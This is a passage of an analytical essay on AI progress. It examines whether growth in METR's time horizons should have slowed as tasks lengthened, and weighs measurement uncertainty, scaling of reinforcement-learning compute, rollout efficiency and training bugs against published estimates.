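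Anthropic's internal data show a larger change. METR spent 11 weeks examining them and estimated that capabilities had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The blogger Zvi gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and stresses that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam counters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record came from catching up with its competitors, since a company that starts from behind can improve faster than the frontier does.

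AI has progressed faster than some people expected and slower than others did. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had acknowledged, however, that real work might differ a good deal from benchmarks.

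Forecasts can miss because people misjudged a steady pace, so these misses are weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed.

### How large a slowdown the data could miss

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so METR has few of them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Its best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes more than a year to grow from 5 hours to 66. The estimate for a single recent model is therefore almost no evidence of whether the pace has changed.

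The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon because it draws on many models, and because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were off by as much as individual people differ. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

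ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would have taken an average tester longer than the recorded times suggest, and METR would presumably be understating the growth in horizons, which would hide an acceleration rather than a slowdown.

Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relation, they found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Increasing AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

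Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly on the scale of task difficulty, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost coincide with METR's horizons, which suggests that the trend didn't get a false boost in 2024 from models moving quickly through this easy stretch. They don't dispute that the growth has been exponential, but they worry that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way on tasks longer than about 30 hours. Horizons could double with little real improvement if difficulty levelled off there, while a steeper rise could make progress appear to slow even though models were improving as fast as ever.

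The tasks may also be a poor sample of real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased group of people. Programs grade every task, few tasks involve limited resources, and none requires the agent to deal with other agents. Like the timing errors, these problems would distort the trend only if the gap between the tests and real work were widening.

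OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of work inside the company to estimate how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

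Naam reads the same kind of data much less favourably. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's real work and nine minutes in Google's. Extrapolations of METR's graph gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations implied. That slow growth is the most direct sign of a slowdown in these data, but it covers only four months at one company. The 80% result also depends heavily on how many of the tasks were vague or impossible, which Naam has to adjust for.

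The data rule out a large slowdown on well-specified software tasks. If the pace since 2024 had halved, the doubling time would now be six or seven months. But the data cannot rule out a slowdown of about a fifth, because METR's January revision changed the estimated trend by that much without any change in the models.

### What a steady trend can hide

It is hard to tell from using the models whether progress has slowed. Goedecke points out that people can easily recognize a model that is less intelligent than they are because they see its mistakes, but once it is more intelligent, they are the ones making mistakes. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 therefore felt enormous, while an equally large jump today might not. He concludes that growth in "raw intelligence" could have slowed without anyone knowing.

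METR's tests largely avoid this problem, since a program can check whether the software works however clever its author was. They measure capability, which Goedecke distinguishes from intelligence. An agent may finish longer tasks because it has a better working memory or is less inclined to give up. That distinction doesn't save the argument about longer tasks, because the argument was about how much more models would be able to do each year, and a model that has learned to persist can do more.

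Even with a better test, nobody could observe how fast horizons would have grown if training on long tasks had taken no more resources than training on short ones. The graph shows only how fast they grew with everything the labs did. In August 2025, some people expected better training environments to make progress jump above its trend, and Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) replied that the trend already included such improvements. The trend may also already include a slowing effect from longer tasks.

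A rough calculation suggests that even a large loss of compute might not show on the graph. Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress. Suppose the move to longer tasks had caused a one-time, permanent loss of three quarters of the labs' compute. Models would now be half a year behind where they could have been. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would make them about a third as long, but they would still be growing at the same rate, so the trend on the graph would look unbroken.

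At Anthropic, using AI to do research may have made up for a slowdown from longer tasks. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess attributes about 80% of the company's speed-up to using its own AI for research. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the AI's help, and that lower figure could easily include some drag from longer tasks. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning from the public report. METR also ruled out extra compute as the cause, whereas the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

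Longer tasks could therefore have required much more training compute without visibly slowing progress. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year. If compute per rollout rises in proportion to task length and the model needs as many rollouts as before, as in the mildest version of the argument, training needs about ten times as much effective compute each year. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute for AI training in general has been growing 10.7-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, but it means that labs could have supplied all the extra compute that longer tasks required each year and still produced the trend METR measured.

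They could not have met the requirements of the harsher version in this way. If noise also makes the number of rollouts grow in proportion to length, the same trend requires a hundredfold increase each year, so something else must have supplied the other factor of ten.

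## More compute for reinforcement learning

The simplest explanation is that training on longer tasks did take more compute, and labs supplied it. Effective compute has grown about as fast as time horizons, roughly tenfold a year, but part of that growth comes from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of physical compute in the largest training runs at only fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If RL's share of this compute had stayed constant, hardware alone could not have kept up with the length of the tasks, but labs have also moved a growing share of their training compute to RL.

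### How RL grew faster than total compute

RL can outgrow the rest of training for as long as its share is rising:

growth in RL compute = growth in total training compute × growth in RL's share

Suppose total training compute grows 5 times a year and RL's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years. The total grows 25-fold and the share 50-fold, so RL compute grows 1,250-fold, or about 35 times a year. Once RL has half of the compute, its share can at most double. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total.

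Published figures suggest the share rose quickly, though they measure different things. DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on RL for R1-Zero, its reasoning model of early 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

Estimates of the RL compute used for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, differ widely. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses an illustration in which o3's RL took a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Redwood Research guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that it took about as much as all of GPT-4's pretraining. If pretraining o3's base model took a similar amount, RL already made up about half of o3's total training compute.

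Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. Redwood Research counts chip time, and RL uses chips inefficiently because the model spends so long generating rollouts. If generation takes 80% of the time, as Wei and colleagues estimated for a small model, an RL run occupies the chips nearly four times as long as a pretraining run with the same number of FLOP. RL could then take up half of the chip time while using only about a fifth of the FLOP. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, wrote in June 2025 that labs were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining, which fits Ord's illustration better.

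At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL used as much compute as pretraining. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

The clearest statements since then come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In February, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model built by scaling RL up 20-fold on the same pretrained model. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own post-training and RL at 85% of total compute.

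Cursor is an unusual case, because Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. Cursor could therefore spend its own money on the later stages. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining a fully open model used most of the GPU-hours, while post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish such figures, so a share of around half for their 2026 models is plausible but unconfirmed.

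OpenAI's models offer some indirect evidence that the extra RL mattered. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and GPT-5 were all built on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL compute alone. Redwood Research thought o3 more likely started from GPT-4.1, but considered GPT-4.1 only slightly better than GPT-4o. Either way, pretraining contributed little to these gains. But the gains may not have come from compute alone, because OpenAI could also have improved its training methods and practice tasks over the same period.

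### Whether compute could have covered the longer tasks

The time horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. If the compute for one rollout rose in proportion and the model needed as many rollouts as before, RL would have needed 27 times as much compute. Compute growing 4- to 5-fold a year would have risen 10- to 15-fold in those 20 months, leaving a factor of about 2 to 3 to explain.

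A rise in RL's share of compute could have supplied the rest. The last column of this table shows what RL's share must have been in March 2025 if its growth to 50% by November 2026 exactly closed the gap.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Growth over 20 months | Factor left to explain | RL share in March 2025 that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 8 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 4 times | 10 | 2.7 | 19% |
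| 5 times | 15 | 1.8 | 27% |
| 6 times | 20 | 1.4 | 37% |

In Ord's illustration, RL made up about 9% of the training compute for o3. If that was typical in early 2025, a rise to half would have multiplied RL's share by 5.5. Combined with the growth in total training compute, RL compute would have grown 55- to 80-fold, two to three times as much as the longer rollouts required. But if RL already used half of the compute, it had already caught up with the rest of training, and the remaining factor of 2 to 3 must have come from somewhere else.

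The growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year is uncertain for this period. Redwood Research expected growth of about 3.5 times a year from 2025 on, because spending was growing 2.6 times a year and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as many FLOP each year. Spending has since grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists November 2026 estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year, so these rates imply that their compute is growing about 6 and 4.5 times a year. These figures include the compute used to serve customers, though, so training compute may not have grown at the same rate.

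The 27-fold rise is also based on measurements from different tasks. METR's change of tasks in January raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. If the November change inflated the latest horizon by as much, the true rise would be about 17-fold, and the factor left to explain would fall from between 2 and 3 to between 1.2 and 1.7.

The gap could be larger if either of two other assumptions is wrong. The calculation holds compute per token fixed, but a lab that uses its extra compute to build a bigger model needs more compute for every token. The calculation also ignores noise. If noise makes the number of rollouts grow in proportion to length, a 27-fold rise in length requires 729 times as much compute. Growth in total compute would then leave a 50- to 70-fold gap, and a 5.5-fold rise in RL's share would only reduce that to about 10-fold.

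Labs may, however, have been able to run more rollouts than their growth in FLOP suggests, because the speed at which chips generate tokens also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity in FLOP grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the capacity to run agents would grow about 2.6 times as much as FLOP over 20 months.

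More compute is thus enough to explain the missing slowdown only in the mildest version of the argument. Even in that version, it could not offset the slowdown again over the next 20 months, because reinforcement learning's share of compute would start at half and could at most double.

### What more RL compute buys

Using more compute for longer rollouts keeps progress going only if the extra compute still improves the model. Ord doubts that it helps much. He compares two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, both showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. One shows how scores changed as OpenAI varied the compute used for RL, and the other as it varied inference compute, the amount the finished model uses to answer.

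A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and the RL line is half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart covering the training of both o1 and o3 has nearly the same slope, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

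Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies found that such a step improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, he concludes that RL would need about a million times as much compute to match one step. This figure is much weaker than the first, because Ord combines two rough exchange rates and applies the result far outside the range of the charts.

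In his view, RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. Most of the improvement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, over its predecessor came from using about 30 times as many tokens. RL therefore also raises the cost users pay each time they use the model.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this evidence is limited. The slopes come from a few points on OpenAI charts with unnumbered axes, although Ord found a later version of the o1 chart that confirms the hundredfold range. Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then. Much of the later effort went into new kinds of work, which AIME scores don't measure.

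The comparison also applies only to problems that a model can already solve by thinking for longer, a limit that matters more for long tasks. Epoch AI points out that RL has also enabled models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of extra inference would have let them complete before. For those tasks, the gains from RL can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference.

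The slope may be shallow partly because rollouts got longer during training. If rollouts lengthen steadily, a hundred times as much compute produces only ten times as many of them. If the score also rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in rollouts, the line of score against compute will be half as steep as it would have been with rollouts of constant length. Ord's charts cannot show whether this happened at OpenAI, but if it did, his figures already include the extra compute for longer rollouts, and he should not count it again.

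### Scaling curves for RL

The lines in OpenAI's charts look straight, but a score cannot rise above 100%, so they must eventually bend. Khatri and colleagues describe the whole path with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

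Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 24% at 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% at 10,000 and 56% at 100,000. Each of these tenfold increases in compute adds 16 points, but the next adds fewer than 4.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this on mathematics problems. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems but not used in training, so the experiment shows predictable progress on one kind of problem and is weaker evidence of progress on new kinds.

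They also found that the training method can change the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model reached it. Their combined recipe produced a slope more than twice that of the method DeepSeek had used, which supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord. However, the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so OpenAI may not have been able to get the same gain.

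In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of a rollout from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model improved more slowly at first, as we would expect if longer tasks slow training, but its estimated ceiling was higher, and it eventually overtook the model with shorter rollouts. Moving to longer rollouts would therefore help a lab with enough compute to reach that point and hurt a lab with less. The rollouts were chains of reasoning about mathematics, though, not days of work by an agent, and Khatri and colleagues leave RL for agents to future research.

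A ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of training problems. In one experiment, a larger model surpassed a smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. A lab that regularly adds new tasks and starts from better models can keep moving to a new curve before the old one flattens, so one flattening curve is not a sign that RL as a whole has stopped working.

It is hard to tell in advance where a curve will flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the training of a model with 14 billion parameters. Both fitted well over the range of the experiment. An S-curve looks almost straight in the middle, so good progress so far does not show whether a ceiling is near.

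### How much of the budget should go to RL

The catch-up may end well before RL takes up all the compute, because RL works badly on a weak model. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) looked for the best division of compute between pretraining and RL. They used chess because experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning about moves, and then used RL on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

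They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. When compute was limited, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best results. As compute grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A formula they fitted across model sizes put the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

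These results suggest that labs were right to increase RL's share as their budgets grew. But the formula covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 500,000 times as much, so the formula is not a reliable guide to the best share for a leading model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that the best share keeps rising. In its theoretical model, the best RL share first grows with the total budget and then shrinks, and pretraining receives the largest share throughout.

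If the best share is closer to 30% than to 100%, labs that have reached 50% have already passed it on this measure. They may still have good reasons to go further, because RL can teach skills that pretraining offers few examples of, such as working for hours with software tools. The chess experiments could not detect that advantage because every model was trained for and given the same kind of test.

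### Forecasts that progress would slow

If RL compute drives progress, progress should visibly slow when the catch-up ends. In the earlier example, RL compute grew 35-fold a year while RL's share was rising and 5-fold a year afterwards, a drop from about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year to 0.7. If each order of magnitude adds the same amount of capability, RL's yearly contribution falls by more than half.

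Several forecasts rest on this reasoning. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought that AI companies had room for about 30 times as much RL compute as o3 had used, and that progress might slow once they had used it up. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling RL another 10 or 100 times, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In early 2026, some forecasters expected growth in time horizons to start slowing that year and to return in 2027 to the older pace of doubling every seven months.

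So far the slowdown has not appeared in METR's time horizons or in Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The forecasts for 2027 can't be tested yet, and measurement uncertainty could hide a mild slowdown. The large labs may also have begun spending as much on RL as on pretraining later than Ord expected. But if they reached that point around the end of 2025, RL compute has since grown at most about twice as fast as total compute, while time horizons have kept growing at nearly the same rate. In that case, something other than RL compute catching up with pretraining has contributed substantially to the growth in horizons.

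Cursor has already reached the limit of the catch-up. Its own training accounts for 85% of the compute, so another tenfold increase in that training would multiply the total by nearly nine. Cursor is instead working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

Larger labs have other sources of compute, with similar limits. Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a small share of the research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, so a lab could move compute from experiments to its main run. Epoch AI also notes that the top labs use a minority of the world's AI compute, so their compute can keep growing faster than the world's supply, but perhaps only for a few more years. The total computing power of chips sold is growing 2.5 times a year.

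The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects runs to approach nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a lab would usually do better to wait and start a run with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a shortage of financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

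Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen if total compute did slow. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, measured as a multiplier on compute. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. They improve faster with more compute for experiments, E. If β is positive, further improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better.

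In the long run, A can grow at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Algorithmic progress therefore becomes proportional to growth in compute. If F is a power law, so that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, the whole result simplifies to:

growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

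Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of horizons. To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family differ in compute but were trained in nearly the same way. The relation between compute and horizon was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

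OpenAI's own projections have compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Given those projections, the model predicts that AI systems with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years.

That slowdown in compute has not happened yet, so data from 2026 cannot test the forecast, but they do weaken the assumption behind it. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a constant trend of doublings every seven months. If the ratio between the two growth rates is fixed and compute previously grew 5 times a year, doublings every 3.6 months would require it to grow more than 20 times a year, and no estimate of training compute comes near that.

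A temporary shift of compute from pretraining to RL could break the ratio in this way, because the model treats all training compute alike. AI systems that speed up research on algorithms could also break it, because the model makes compute the only input to that research. If the shift to RL caused the faster growth, horizons should return to the slower trend even before growth in total compute slows, whereas faster growth caused by better research could continue for longer. A slowdown in compute might also take time to affect AI models, and Redwood Research suggests a lag of perhaps two to three years.

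## Making each attempt cheaper and faster

If the compute in a rollout rises in proportion to task length, growth in total training compute accounts for all but a factor of about 2 to 3 of the increase between March 2025 and November 2026. A lab can close a gap of that size without extra chips by getting the same work out of fewer tokens, using less compute on each token, or wasting less chip time.

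### Human hours and model tokens

METR measures tasks in human hours, while a lab pays for tokens:

cost of an attempt = human hours × tokens per human hour × cost per token

The middle term doesn't have to stay the same as tasks get longer. Suppose the online shop needs the same small change in 400 files. A person might spend a whole day on it, but an agent can write a short script that makes all the changes, and a script for 4,000 files would be just as short.

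Goedecke gives a similar example from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and more than a million for twenty. A program that generates the moves is the same length for both. By Goedecke's account, the models could easily have written such a program, but they failed because they refused to write out many hundreds of moves.

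Other tasks are short for people but long for agents. An experienced engineer may recognize a rare bug within an hour, while an agent uses hundreds of thousands of tokens on wrong guesses.

Redwood Research compared the cost of using AI agents and people for the same tasks. Among tasks the models completed, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was no higher for long tasks than for short ones. The ratio also did not rise from one frontier model to the next when measured at each model's 50% time horizon.

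A constant ratio means that a task ten times as long costs about ten times as much. On average, then, cost doesn't seem to grow faster than task length, as it would if attention made a rollout ten times as long eighty times as expensive. But the comparison within each model covers only successful attempts, and a lab doing RL also pays for failed ones.

Redwood Research also capped AI spending at a fraction of the human cost. Even with a cap of 1/32, time horizons doubled about every three months. If a person costs $120 an hour, that cap gives an agent about $100 for a 27-hour task.

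Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* reaches the opposite conclusion. He divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate, and finds moderate evidence that this rate is rising exponentially. If he is right, cost grows faster than task length, and the lack of a visible slowdown is harder to explain. Epoch AI objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they were released, and so missed how much cheaper the same work becomes later. That objection is fair if the question is what users will eventually pay, but Ord's choice of models is right for RL because labs train their newest models.

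### What falling prices leave out

Epoch AI illustrates the fall in prices with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninefold drop. Each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. Threefold in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

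Some of the fall comes from smaller models catching up with older, larger ones, often through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Models have also become less wordy. Anthropic shortened Claude's reasoning considerably between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and models can now do more while computing a single token, so they need to write out less.

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. A lab that wants to use the job for RL has to train on it while it is still expensive, because by the time it costs $500, the best models will probably pass every time and learn nothing from it. At $50,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $3.2 million.

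Distillation doesn't get around this, since the large model must exist before a small one can imitate it. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a given level of ability may have fallen less than benchmarks suggest. It also suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents however they are trained.

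The savings in frontier training are therefore smaller than the drop in prices for a fixed level of capability. Frontier training benefits only from savings that also apply to the newest model, such as shorter reasoning and cheaper tokens.

### Fewer operations and faster tokens

For long rollouts, the largest potential saving is in attention. With sparse attention, each token attends to only a limited number of earlier tokens instead of all of them.

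A lab can also use fewer parameters to process each token. Mixture-of-experts models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but do no calculations for that token.

The table applies both changes to a model with 100 billion parameters. It assumes that sparse attention looks back at 2,000 tokens and that the mixture-of-experts version uses a quarter of the parameters at a time.

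| Model | FLOP for 500,000 tokens | FLOP for 5 million tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 100 billion active parameters | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 84-fold |
| Sparse attention, 100 billion active parameters | 4.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 10-fold |
| Sparse attention, 25 billion active parameters | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 10-fold |

Using fewer parameters reduces the compute for short and long rollouts by the same factor. Sparse attention makes compute rise less steeply with length, as does having the agent regularly summarize its context. The real saving from sparse attention is smaller than in the table, because the model also has to select which earlier tokens to attend to. If it scores all of them, the compute for that step still grows with the square of the length, although each score can take very little.

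Other improvements generate tokens faster without changing the number of FLOP, mainly by cutting the time spent fetching parameters from memory. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. Hardware that reads 8 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to fetch them for each token, which limits each rollout to 40 tokens a second, however many rollouts share the fetch. Storing the parameters in 8 bits each raises the limit to 80. Labs get such gains gradually, since past number formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*.

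Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each fetch. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects and adding one of its own. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has a probability a of acceptance, then:

average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of acceptance, each pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. The speedup is somewhat smaller because drafting takes time. The usual rule for accepting tokens leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, so the method speeds up rollouts without making them worse. In RL, however, the large model keeps changing, so the lab has to keep retraining the small one to keep its guesses accurate.

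Newer chips also make rollouts cheaper, but they are one reason training compute has grown so quickly, so counting them here would count them twice. The same applies to lower precision where it lets chips do more operations per second. Sparse attention, fewer active parameters and fewer tokens reduce the compute each rollout needs, so their savings are additional to the growth in compute. A lab that halved its tokens and cut its active parameters by a third would need only a third of the compute per rollout, enough to cover the gap in the mildest version of the argument.

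The leading labs don't publish these details, so it isn't clear how much of the saving came after March 2025. They may also have used it for larger models. That would fit the higher price of GPT-5.2's tokens, although prices also reflect what customers will pay.

### Letting slow rollouts finish late

With asynchronous RL, training doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in a batch. Some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train on the finished ones and regularly send back new parameters, so a slow rollout delays only its own grading.

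The likely speedup depends on how long the chips sit idle. If the rollout phase takes 80% of a run and the chips are idle for 60% of that phase, roughly the figures from Wei and colleagues and BubbleSpec, then they are idle for 48 of every 100 hours. Removing those hours would make the run 1.9 times as fast. This is close to Agent Lightning's twofold speedup, though the figures come from different systems. The gain is available only once, because a lab can't remove the same idle time again when tasks get even longer.

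Calendar time can shrink by more. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. These would take about 20 months if each waited for a rollout as long as the basket feature's. With an asynchronous update every ten minutes, they would take 72 days, provided the lab had enough chips to supply finished rollouts at that rate.

Partial rollouts are a compromise between waiting and full asynchrony. The lab stops generation after a set number of tokens, say 50,000, and trains on the attempts that have finished. It saves the unfinished ones and continues them with the updated model in the next round. An attempt at the basket feature would span ten rounds. After each update, the intermediate results stored for attention are out of date, and the lab must either recalculate them or accept the mismatch. Recalculating is fairly quick because, as in training, the chips can process the existing tokens in parallel.

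Both methods make the data stale, because some of a rollout's tokens may be ones that the updated model would no longer write. A lab can correct for this by weighting each token:

weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

An exact correction for a whole rollout multiplies the weights of all its tokens, and over long rollouts the product can become enormous. If each weight were 1.0001, the product over 500,000 tokens would be about 5 × 10^21, and that rollout would far outweigh all the others. Labs can instead weight each token separately and cap the weights, which keeps training stable but leaves some error uncorrected.

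Staleness gets worse as tasks get longer. With an update every ten minutes, the basket rollout spans twice as many updates as Wei and colleagues allowed. A rollout of five million tokens takes 14 hours and spans 83 updates. The lab could update less often and use more rollouts each time, but it would get fewer updates in the same number of weeks. Short rollouts also finish first, so early on an asynchronous run learns mostly from tasks that the model quickly completes or abandons.

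Labs usually generate rollouts with one program and train the model with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token, even when the rollout is fresh. Patel's *notes on pretraining parallelisms* (2026) relay a warning from someone in the field that this causes subtle biases, which matter a great deal for RL but not when the same model serves users. A faster generation program can therefore make training worse if its rounding differs too much from the training program's.

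### Bugs as lost compute

Goedecke's own explanation for the missing slowdown is that fixing mistakes might save enough compute to outweigh the inefficiency of longer tasks. He argues that the efficiency of complex software depends less on how many genius ideas it contains than on how many "boneheaded mistakes". His example, which also involves rounding, is a bug in the first training run of GPT-4.

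The story is hearsay. Goedecke saw it in a tweet and later found that it came from Patel's notes. Patel introduces it with "apparently", after a conversation with someone he does not name. Neither cites a document or a witness from OpenAI.

The mechanism, at least, is real. During training, chips add up a huge number of small adjustments to the parameters, and in the story they did so in FP16, a 16-bit number format. As *Rounding Errors of FP16 and its impact in Machine Learning* explains, between 1,024 and 2,048 FP16 can represent only whole numbers, and above 2,048 only even ones. If you keep adding 1, the total gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. Adding ten thousand ones therefore gives about a fifth of the right answer. (Patel says the sum gets stuck at 1,024, which would make it ten times too small.) The usual protection is to keep the running total in a more precise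 format.

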